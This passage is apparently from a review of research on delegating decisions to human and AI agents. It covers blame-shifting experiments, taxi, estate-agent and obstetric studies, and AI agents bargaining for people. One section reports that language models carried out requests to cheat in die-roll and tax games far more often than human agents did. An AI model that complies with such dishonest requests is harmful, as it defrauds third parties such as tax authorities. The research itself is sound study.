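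A principal who chose the unfair split herself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment by the recipients. If she delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, she lost only 1.31 points on average and the delegate lost 3.96. Principals acted as if they expected this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when they could not. When punishment was possible, delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning principals an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

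Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that divides blame according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad result. If recipients had correctly guessed how often people would choose each option, they would have put the chance of an unfair split at 39% before anyone acted. It rose to 40% when the principal delegated, because four in ten delegates chose unfairly, and to 100% once the delegate chose unfairly. By this measure, the principal deserves about 2% of the blame, but she received 25% of the pair's punishment. The measure still predicted punishment across the experiments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions did.

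Delegating to a die protected the principal less than delegating to an agent. She lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split and 4.64 when she chose it herself. Although a die can't be blamed, some recipients apparently considered leaving the split to chance better than choosing the unfair one. In another variant, the principal could only choose the fair split or delegate, so an unfair split was possible only if she delegated. She lost 1.53 points when the split was unfair, hardly more than in the main game.

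Recipients kept punishing mainly the delegate over ten rounds with changing partners, while the principals' delegation rate rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe a 2011 experiment by Lucas Coffman in which a principal could take all the money from an intermediary, leaving nothing to share with the recipient. Observers punished the principal less for this than for keeping the money directly, even though the intermediary had no choice to make.

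### Cheating through a machine

A machine can't lose points, so it is a poor target for punishment. It may still make cheating easier for the person who uses it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of which use a standard test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports it, and receives the reported number in US cents. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earns 60.

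Some of the participants reported for themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, using one of three interfaces:

| How the participant reports | What cheating requires | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Stating a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules | Telling the machine which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Picking a set of example reports that contains inflated numbers | About 50% |
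| By setting a goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected the last two interfaces to increase cheating, because participants using them never have to put the lie into words. They hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when participants wrote rules, since a rule that turns a two into a six spells out the lie completely. Having a machine tell the lie therefore seems to reduce honesty somewhat, and vague instructions reduce it much further.

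The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings was for full accuracy, so a participant who chose at random would look dishonest six times out of seven. However, random choice would put only a sixth of these apparent cheaters at full profit, whereas between a third and a half of the participants who cheated with the dial chose that setting.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for an AI system. About a quarter of the instructions, by the writers' own account, asked for some cheating in the die game. Participants did not ask for more cheating from machines than from people. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a game in which participants declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Participants wanted human agents to declare slightly more of their income (85.0%) than machines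 (82.9%).

The agents themselves differed far more. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions for the die game and paid them a bonus for complying. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the institute that led the research, gives the rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible:

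| | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The gap remained when people and machines each received instructions written for the other, so the wording doesn't explain it. In the die game, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other three models in 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the agents that people use in late 2026. The results about what people ask for depend much less on the model. For the three interfaces, Köbis and colleagues measured what participants told the machine to do, without using a language model.

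The researchers also tried adding warnings, either in the system prompt or at the end of the participant's instructions. The mildest was a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and the strictest was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best, especially in the participant's instructions. Relying on such bans would be difficult for developers, who would have to foresee each form of cheating and add a separate ban for it. GPT-4 responded to the warnings much more readily than the three newer models did.

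### When not knowing suits the principal

These experiments suggest that an agent's opacity, which has so far appeared mostly as a problem for the principal, can also benefit her at someone else's expense. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting algorithm whose seller marketed it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024 over alleged price-fixing. A landlord can use such a product simply because he wants higher rents, and he may sincerely not know if it gets them by coordinating with his competitors. A clear record of how the software set each rent would help his tenants but remove his excuse, so he has little reason to pay extra for one.

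People can use an excuse to avoid blame from others or to ease their own conscience. There is good evidence that they seek the first kind of excuse, because Bartling and Fischbacher's principals delegated three times as often once somebody could punish them. It is less certain that they seek the second kind. Participants cheated more when the interface was vague, even though nobody could check their die rolls. But when Köbis and colleagues let people choose between delegating and reporting for themselves, about half delegated whichever interface was offered, although the researchers had predicted that vaguer interfaces would attract more people. People seem to take advantage of a vague interface when they have one, but not to seek one out.

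Some principals knowingly choose dishonest agents. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw a series of each agent's past reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. None of these experiments offered the most direct test, a choice between a transparent agent and an otherwise identical opaque one.

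If principals do gain from opacity, we can't rely on them to demand agents they can check when the harm falls on others. Those others, such as tenants or tax authorities, would need their own access to the agent's records, whoever is legally responsible. Köbis and colleagues suggest avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always giving people the option not to delegate. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the experiments with written instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

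### Small stakes and artificial tasks

The sums in these experiments are small. A participant who cheated fully on ten die rolls gained about 25 cents, and a principal in Bartling and Fischbacher's game gained about $10 from an unfair split before any punishment. Some of the 95% who reported honestly when 25 cents was at stake might cheat for $2,500. The die-roll test does predict fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory, but that evidence concerns people acting for themselves. It doesn't establish that someone who turns a dial towards profit in an experiment would give an accountant similar instructions.

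It is hard to tell whether higher stakes would make people more or less willing to sacrifice earnings for control. Someone who gives up 8 points to stay in charge might not give up a year's salary. But people also care more about their bodies and homes than about a card, so they might want more control over those decisions. The 50-round card game paid an average of about $75, roughly twice as much as the shorter one, and principals still kept control in over 40% of the later rounds. This is only a weak test of higher stakes, because the payment also covered a much longer session.

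The experiments also leave out licences, lasting relationships and most of what makes an agent an expert. In the card game, the principal can learn everything the agent knows by spending the same number of points on effort. If the agent overrules her, she can be sure that she would have done better alone. A patient can't acquire a surgeon's knowledge so easily, and she rarely finds out what she would have chosen with it. She therefore has less reason to regret delegating, and the preference for control may be weaker in complex matters than in the card game. Freer and colleagues saw more delegation in their hardest task, which is consistent with this, though their participants may simply have wanted help.

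## Field records of human intermediaries

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* in 1973 for a good whose value the buyer can't easily judge even after using it. The seller usually also decides how much of it the buyer needs. A mechanic who tells a driver her brakes are worn out earns money by replacing them. Her car will stop properly with the new brakes whether or not the old ones would have lasted another year, so she never finds out if he was right.

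Economists distinguish three ways of cheating a customer. *Overtreatment* means providing more than she needs, such as new brakes for a car whose brakes are fine. *Undertreatment* means providing too little to solve her problem. *Overcharging* means billing her for something she didn't get, such as new brakes that the mechanic never fitted.

To measure this cheating, a researcher has to know what an honest mechanic would have done, and usually knows no more about that than the customer does. One solution is to compare how agents treat clients who know little with how they treat clients who know a lot. If both kinds of client need the same thing, ignorance explains any worse treatment the less informed clients get.

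### Taxi passengers in Athens

A taxi ride is a credence good for anyone who doesn't know the city. An unnecessary detour is clearer evidence of cheating than an unnecessary car repair, because a mechanic may just be overcautious, while a detour rarely benefits anyone except the driver. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, used taxi rides to measure cheating in Athens. As Balafoutas (2013) describes in *Don’t get taken for a ride*, five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, working in groups of three. One passenger in each group only named the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Fare rules are the same all over Greece, so speaking English suggested that he didn't know those either.

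Most drivers were honest, but detours were about twice as long for the two passengers who admitted not knowing the city as for the local. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers, but only about 5% of the Greek speakers.

Drivers therefore cheated each passenger mainly on what he seemed not to know. They took the Greek visitor on detours but usually billed him correctly. In an earlier version of the study, based on 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) use this pattern to rule out other explanations. If drivers had favoured locals only because locals might complain or ride with them again, the Greek visitor should also have fared better than the foreigner on detours, but he didn't.

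The researchers tracked those 174 rides with hidden satellite loggers. The average trip was 12.9 km, including about 1 km of unnecessary driving. When drivers overcharged, they took a modest €4.30 too much on average, mostly through invented surcharges. The early version found some signs that drivers cheated well-dressed passengers more, but the published study found no effect of apparent income.

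Averages can hide large differences between agents. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that detours were common in New York, but that some drivers took them on almost every trip and the others almost never did. A driver's full record would therefore easily show which kind he was.

Passengers spending someone else's money get an even worse deal. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter sent passengers on another set of rides in Athens. All of them said they didn't know the city, and half also asked for a receipt because their employer would reimburse them. Quartz's *Don’t ask for a receipt* reports that across 400 rides, drivers were 17% more likely to overcharge the passengers who asked for a receipt, and those passengers' fares were 7% higher. The drivers added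 false charges rather than taking longer routes, perhaps because a detour would still have taken up the passenger's time. The passenger in these rides is also an agent, acting for an employer who pays the fare but never sees the meter.

### Estate agents who sell their own homes

An estate agent knows better than most of her clients what a house should fetch. If they wait for a better offer, she bears most of the expense and effort of extra viewings and advertising but gets very little of the gain. Suppose she keeps 1.5% of the sale price after sharing the commission with her firm and the buyer's side. If she holds out for another $10,000 and gets it, she earns $150 and her client gets most of the rest. She therefore has a reason to persuade him to accept an early offer.

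A real estate agent who sells her own home is both principal and agent, so the conflict of interest between the two disappears. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared such sales with sales that agents handled for clients. Adjusted for recorded differences between the houses, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas found a premium of 3% to 7% when agents sold their own condominiums.

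On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent with a 1.5% share would give up only about $167 by selling a client's house for that much less. A quick sale would be good advice for clients in more of a hurry than agents, but only if they were willing to give up nearly $1,200 for each day saved, which few sellers would be. It is harder to rule out that agents own better houses, or keep them in better condition, in ways that sales records don't capture, so some of the 3.7% may have nothing to do with disloyalty.

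### Doctors who give birth

A doctor who becomes a patient knows much more about her treatment than most patients do. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, studied how often doctors have a caesarean section when they give birth. American insurers typically pay an obstetrician several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, although the operation takes less time on average. But about 15% of births in California take place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a kind of insurer. This HMO pays nearly all its doctors a salary and bears the cost of the operation itself, so both the doctors and the hospital have a reason to avoid caesareans.

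Johnson and Rehavi matched California's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with its register of licensed physicians. They looked at first births of single babies to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. That left more than 580,000 births, including 3,286 to physicians. These were the caesarean rates before any adjustment:

| | Physicians | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
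| Hospitals not owned by the HMO | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Hospitals owned by the HMO | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Among mothers who gave birth outside the HMO's hospitals, physicians had a caesarean rate 2.1 percentage points (about 7%) lower than other mothers did, after adjustment for health and background. The whole difference came from operations that doctors decided on during labour, when guidelines are often vague and patients can't get an independent second opinion. Other mothers' caesarean rate was nearly 5 points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, while physicians' adjusted rate was about the same in both. The payment system apparently affected treatment mainly for patients who couldn't judge the advice. However, only 520 physicians gave birth in the HMO's hospitals, so the study could have missed a real difference of several points between their rates there and elsewhere.

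Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were physicians had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers, and their babies did at least as well. In the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were not physicians had more tears and more heavy bleeding than similar mothers elsewhere, although fewer had major surgery. An incentive to operate too little can evidently harm patients too.

In data from Texas, physicians were 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician, which counts against the explanation that physicians pick better obstetricians. The gap was about 4 percentage points for physicians in specialties relevant to childbirth, such as surgery and anaesthesia, and only about 1 point for the rest. This difference counts against the explanation that obstetricians take more care over a colleague, since that shouldn't depend on the colleague's specialty.

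Childbirth may be unusual. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) compared how closely care followed medical guidelines when the patients were physicians and when they were not, across a wider range of treatments. The physicians' care followed the guidelines only slightly more closely, and not in every case. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, quotes the researchers' suggestion that even patients who know nearly everything relevant may defer to their doctors. A woman in labour can object to one clear proposal, whereas wasteful care often consists of many small tests and prescriptions that hardly anyone would argue about. If Frakes and colleagues are right, giving patients more information would prevent only a small part of this wasteful care.

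### Clients who manage alone

None of these studies includes an ordinary client who acted without an agent. A visitor who rented a car in Athens might have taken a longer detour than any of the taxi drivers did. A homeowner who sold his house himself might have lost more than 3.7%, or come out ahead by saving the commission. The studies measure how much better agents could have served their clients, but even badly served clients may have been right to delegate.

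Comparing informed with uninformed clients also misses any harm common to both groups. If obstetricians recommended the same useless test to every patient, including physicians, the comparison would show no difference.

The evidence is best for the simplest services. Researchers could detect cheating by taxi drivers in Athens because they could work out the shortest route afterwards. Nobody can work out the best choices in a long lawsuit or a complicated cancer case that way, so researchers know much less about how loyal agents are when clients depend on them most.

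### What representatives know about voters

A taxi driver knows that his passenger wants the short route, but a legislator who wants to do what her constituents want may still fail because she is wrong about what that is.

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians how much support various policies had in their own districts, and compared the answers with estimates from opinion polls. Across nine issues, politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans made the largest errors, even among politicians from the same district. One likely reason is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly Republican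 legislators.

Politicians outside the United States do little better. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The politicians' estimates were often far off, and they regularly misjudged which side of an issue the majority was on. They were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens guessing the same figures, and they also misjudged their own parties' voters. Pilet and colleagues (2024) found that, as in the United States, most of these politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was.

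Better information doesn't help if representatives don't use it. Kalla and Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

Polls are an imperfect standard for judging politicians. Many voters have never thought about the questions that pollsters ask, for the reasons Downs gave, and might answer differently after an hour's discussion. A politician who seems to misread her district may be thinking of the people who care enough to vote on the issue. But this would hardly explain why politicians in several countries err in the same direction. Representing people as faithfully as human representatives do is therefore a modest standard for AI agents, although predicting one person's choice differs from estimating what a majority thinks.

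### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when every seat is filled and meets eight times a year. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed out nearly everything the members had said and kept the typescripts.

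Most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned that transcripts of their meetings had been kept on a conference call on 15 October 1993. Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy, was then pressing it to disclose more. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under pressure, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended this policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected publication.

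*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) makes this comparison for 1989 to 1997. Prat's model predicts that publication would do harm, because agents conform when principals can watch their choices. Other theory predicts a benefit, which economists call *discipline*, because members who expect outsiders to judge them will prepare more thoroughly.

The structure of the meetings makes it possible to look for both effects. Members first describe the state of the economy, which they have spent weeks studying, and then discuss what to do about interest rates. Greenspan spoke first in the second part and the others responded to his proposal, so conformity should appear there.

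Hansen and colleagues counted words, questions and numbers, and used a machine-learning method to measure what members talked about. The method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without a preset list of topics. It produced 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, and expressed each member's remarks as a mixture of them. The economist Ellen Meade had already read the transcripts for those years and noted who voiced disagreement with Greenspan. The researchers used her notes to work out which mixtures of topics went with disagreement.

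After 1993, members used about 30% more words when discussing interest rates, but spoke 16% fewer times and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Publication need not be the cause, since the economy was changing too, and the Federal Reserve had begun to edit the transcripts lightly. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. Someone new to the Federal Reserve still has a reputation to make, so publication should affect her more than a veteran, while a change in the economy should affect both. These are the changes for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years' experience:

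| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Times spoken | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Topics covered | Less like colleagues' | Narrower range |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and new subjects to the first discussion, as discipline predicts. In the second they spoke up less and agreed more, as conformity predicts. When the researchers pretended that the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these effects. The evidence on disagreement is the weakest, because the result loses statistical significance if the method uses 70 topics instead of 40, and Meade's original notes don't show it clearly either.

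To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence much as a search engine ranks web pages. A member has influence if influential colleagues later talk about the topics she raised. Newcomers' influence rose after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure, and Greenspan largely determined policy. The researchers conclude that discipline outweighed conformity.

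This conclusion is less secure than the finding that both effects exist. The committee tends to discuss similar things from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who repeats the common view will appear to have predicted what her colleagues say later. This objection has less force within a single meeting, where newcomers' remarks about the economy became less like everyone else's, but their colleagues took up more of their topics in the discussion of interest rates that followed. Hansen and colleagues don't claim that this influence improved interest-rate decisions, and someone with plenty of data can still talk a committee into a mistake.

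One recommendation is to publish the parts of a meeting that reward preparation and keep the open debate private. The Bank of England does roughly this. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay.

### Publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly

The Federal Reserve's members expected economists, bankers and politicians to read their words years later. In Vietnam, a one-party state, delegates to the National Assembly have to worry instead about the officials who vet candidates before anyone votes.

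For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) arranged for an online newspaper to publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, showing what they had done in the sessions where delegates question ministers. Random choice makes this a cleaner test than the events of 1993, because nothing else should have distinguished these delegates from the rest. On average, the publicity had no detectable effect. But in provinces where many people used the internet, and so could read the profiles, profiled delegates took less part in the sessions than the others and were less likely to be re-elected.

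Malesky and colleagues argue that transparency improves legislators' work in democracies because voters can reward it. In Vietnam, a delegate who asks a minister awkward questions in front of a large audience risks offending the officials who decide whether she can stand again, and readers who approve of her questions can't protect her. But the researchers didn't assign internet access at random. Provinces with more of it are also richer and more urban, so delegates there may have reacted differently for some other reason.

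## Experiments in which AI agents choose and bargain for one person

An owner sells a house only once, so she never learns what a different estate agent would have got for it. Researchers can give an AI agent the same sale many times, change the model or the instructions each time, and compare the results. They can also ask the client what she would have chosen herself, which is the most direct test of how faithfully the agent represents her.

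### Describing preferences or showing them

Principals can tell an agent what they want (what economists call *stated preference*) or let it infer this from their earlier choices (*revealed preference*). A description can be very precise and still leave something out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Her past bookings might have shown that she avoids layovers, though a handful of bookings would fit many different preferences.

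Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in early 2026 with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Each participant had two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received only the 13 choices and the other only the instructions. The participant then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent picked the same lottery. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because the agents' picks could determine their bonus. They didn't know that anyone would compare their new choices with the agents' picks, so they had no incentive to choose in line with what they had written.

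| What the agent knew about the person | Share of her later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The agent did as well with two choices as with written instructions, unless those choices came from the easy problems, where one lottery was usually clearly better.

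The difference between 74% and 71% is less than half a choice out of 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the person already matched 65%, so her choices added 9 points and her instructions only 6. No agent could match every choice, because people often choose differently when they see the same pair of lotteries again. A standard economic formula, which estimates each person's attitude to risk from her choices, matched 75%, so Claude used the choices about as well as economists usually do.

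The instructions did worse mainly because of how people wrote them. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. These preferences can evidently be put into words, but most people left out information the agent needed. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote descriptions that were only about as useful as people's own, although GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it worked from Claude's.

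Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose someone chooses $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40. She may well choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30, although this is the same choice with both probabilities divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this reversal, which is a form of the Allais paradox. To instruct an agent properly, she would have to explain how she feels about risk and that certainty matters to her in its own right. Ellis and Huang's problems could reveal up to four such patterns in each person. Choices and instructions worked about equally well for people who showed none. Each pattern a person showed was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for instructions, but only 2.6 points lower for choices.

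Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of the participants and worse for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants also had to pick which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. This test is slightly harsh, since one agent can beat the other by a single choice out of 13 through luck.

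A principal could give her agent both her choices and her instructions, but these sometimes conflicted. When they favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The same person would therefore get different decisions from different companies' models, and would probably not know why.

A person's past choices are a limited guide to what they want. Someone trying to eat less may not want an agent to repeat last month's food order, and a patient choosing a cancer operation for the first time has made no earlier choices of that kind for an agent to learn from.

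### The same goal, different instructions

Lottery players want different things, so their agents should behave differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave everyone the same goal and tested whether people's agents would still get different results. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000 for one, so the agents were bargaining over how to divide $4,000. Each participant wrote separate instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as she liked before submitting them. Her bonus rose with the amount her agents won. Other participants bargained over the same car in person.

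Although the agents were built on the same software, the prices they settled on varied at least as much as those of people who bargained for themselves. The text of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation. Some of the rest was chance, because a language model can produce different negotiations from identical instructions. The participants' characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them except what the participants had written.

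People's gender and personality predicted their agents' results, but sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining in person, so an agent does not simply reproduce how its principal would have bargained. *Agentic Interactions* calls skill at instructing an AI agent *machine fluency*, and this skill varied with the kind of person writing the instructions. Two people with the same aim and the same software could therefore pay different prices for the same car, and the one who paid more might never suspect that her instructions were the reason.

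*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people submitted instructions for negotiating agents, and the researchers scored each set for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often. Dominant agents won more for themselves in the deals they reached, but left less value for the two sides to share. A principal who badly needs a deal should therefore want a different agent from one who can easily go elsewhere.

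### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A principal who doubts her agent can make the final decision herself. Three-player bargaining experiments have tested how much she loses by doing so. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has her own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns to propose trades, and each keeps any gain in the value of her chips.

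Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If they swap ten blue chips for ten green ones, the first player gains $3 and the second gains $4, for a total of $7. If they swap only three for three, the total is $2.10. Groups of people tended to make modest, fair-looking trades, and on average got 54% of the possible gains.

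In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three games each, with a different kind of AI help in each. An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move, and the player couldn't change it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could move without help in every game. The AI had the exact value of each chip to its player, so players didn't have to describe their preferences.

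| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of possible gains the group achieved | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Share of offers made with AI help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain from an accepted offer made with AI help | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain from an accepted offer made without it | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned control, which principals in Fehr and colleagues' card game also gave up points to keep. Players were deliberately not told how good the AI was, so some may have wanted a veto only because they didn't know whether to trust it.

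Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between delegates and the other two, the adviser and the coach, to a "human filter". A delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged, but players could change or ignore what the adviser or coach suggested. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30% of players changed their own offer after hearing from the coach, and they nearly always ignored the coach when it disagreed with their decision to accept or refuse a trade. In each case, the player moved the trade back towards what people do without help.

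Judging by the individual trades, this filter seems to be only part of the explanation. Players made 158 accepted offers with the adviser's help, including those they edited, and these were worth almost as much as the delegate's 160. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the two kinds of game came from trades that players proposed with no AI help, which were more common and worth more in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bold offers improved everyone's trading, but the adviser's equally good offers had no such effect. They also suspect that the better bargainers chose to play for themselves when the only help available was a delegate.

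The gain from delegates is uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. It is measured against players in an earlier study by Qian and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues describe the conditions as identical, but they report that the earlier players received a base payment of $10, while Qian and colleagues report $4. The AI also took about 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players with an adviser or a coach less time to think.

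The 62% is the group's result, and a principal cares mainly about her own. The evidence that individuals gained from access to a delegate is weaker, and in the delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer did slightly better than those who did. Players who preferred the adviser may therefore not have been making a mistake for themselves, even if their preference hurt the group.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

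For a week in December 2025, AI agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted advertisements on the company's chat system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

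Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants didn't know about this comparison.

The stronger model got better results by most objective measures, but its clients hardly noticed:

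| | Effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Client's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, compared with 4.06 |

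The average item cost about $20, so each price effect was roughly an eighth of the price. Someone who took part in five or six deals, about the average in the real market, would have lost around $14 by having the weaker agent. A few differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller and $35 when the weaker one was, largely because the weaker model asked for only $40 at first.

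Before they learned which market was real, participants saw what they had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Twenty-eight were represented by the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's.

This is more direct evidence of what clients can see than the taxi and caesarean studies, which compared informed and uninformed clients. Anthropic knew which agent was weaker, because it had assigned the models at random, and it could ask the same people about both. The participants saw the full results from both agents, whereas an ordinary client sees the results of only one, and they still couldn't reliably tell which agent had served them better.

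One reason is that the results were hard to compare. Only 44 items sold in both mixed markets with a different model selling each time, so most people were comparing different collections of goods. Unless her bike also sold in the other market, a seller who got $38 for it could not learn that it might have fetched $65. The fairness question could not reveal such a loss either, because a buyer who paid $14 for a lamp that her agent could have got for $12 might still consider the price fair to both sides.

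Twenty-eight people are too few to show how often clients can tell the difference. If 70% of people preferred what the stronger model got them, a sample of that size would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result. Some of the 11 may also have been right, because a weaker agent can by chance get its client something she loves, which matters more to her than a few dollars.

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, so they probably trusted Claude more than most people would. The median price was $12, which gave them little reason to study each deal. Anthropic did not set up the market to be especially competitive, and it has since replaced both models. Larger sums would give clients more reason to look closely, but a person who sells one house through one agent has fewer deals to compare than these employees did.

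### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

Anthropic's employees could ask Claude to bargain in a friendly or aggressive way, but their choice made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had also told Claude to ask for higher prices. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic notes that this doesn't fit well with the car experiment, in which Imas and colleagues found that people's instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference.

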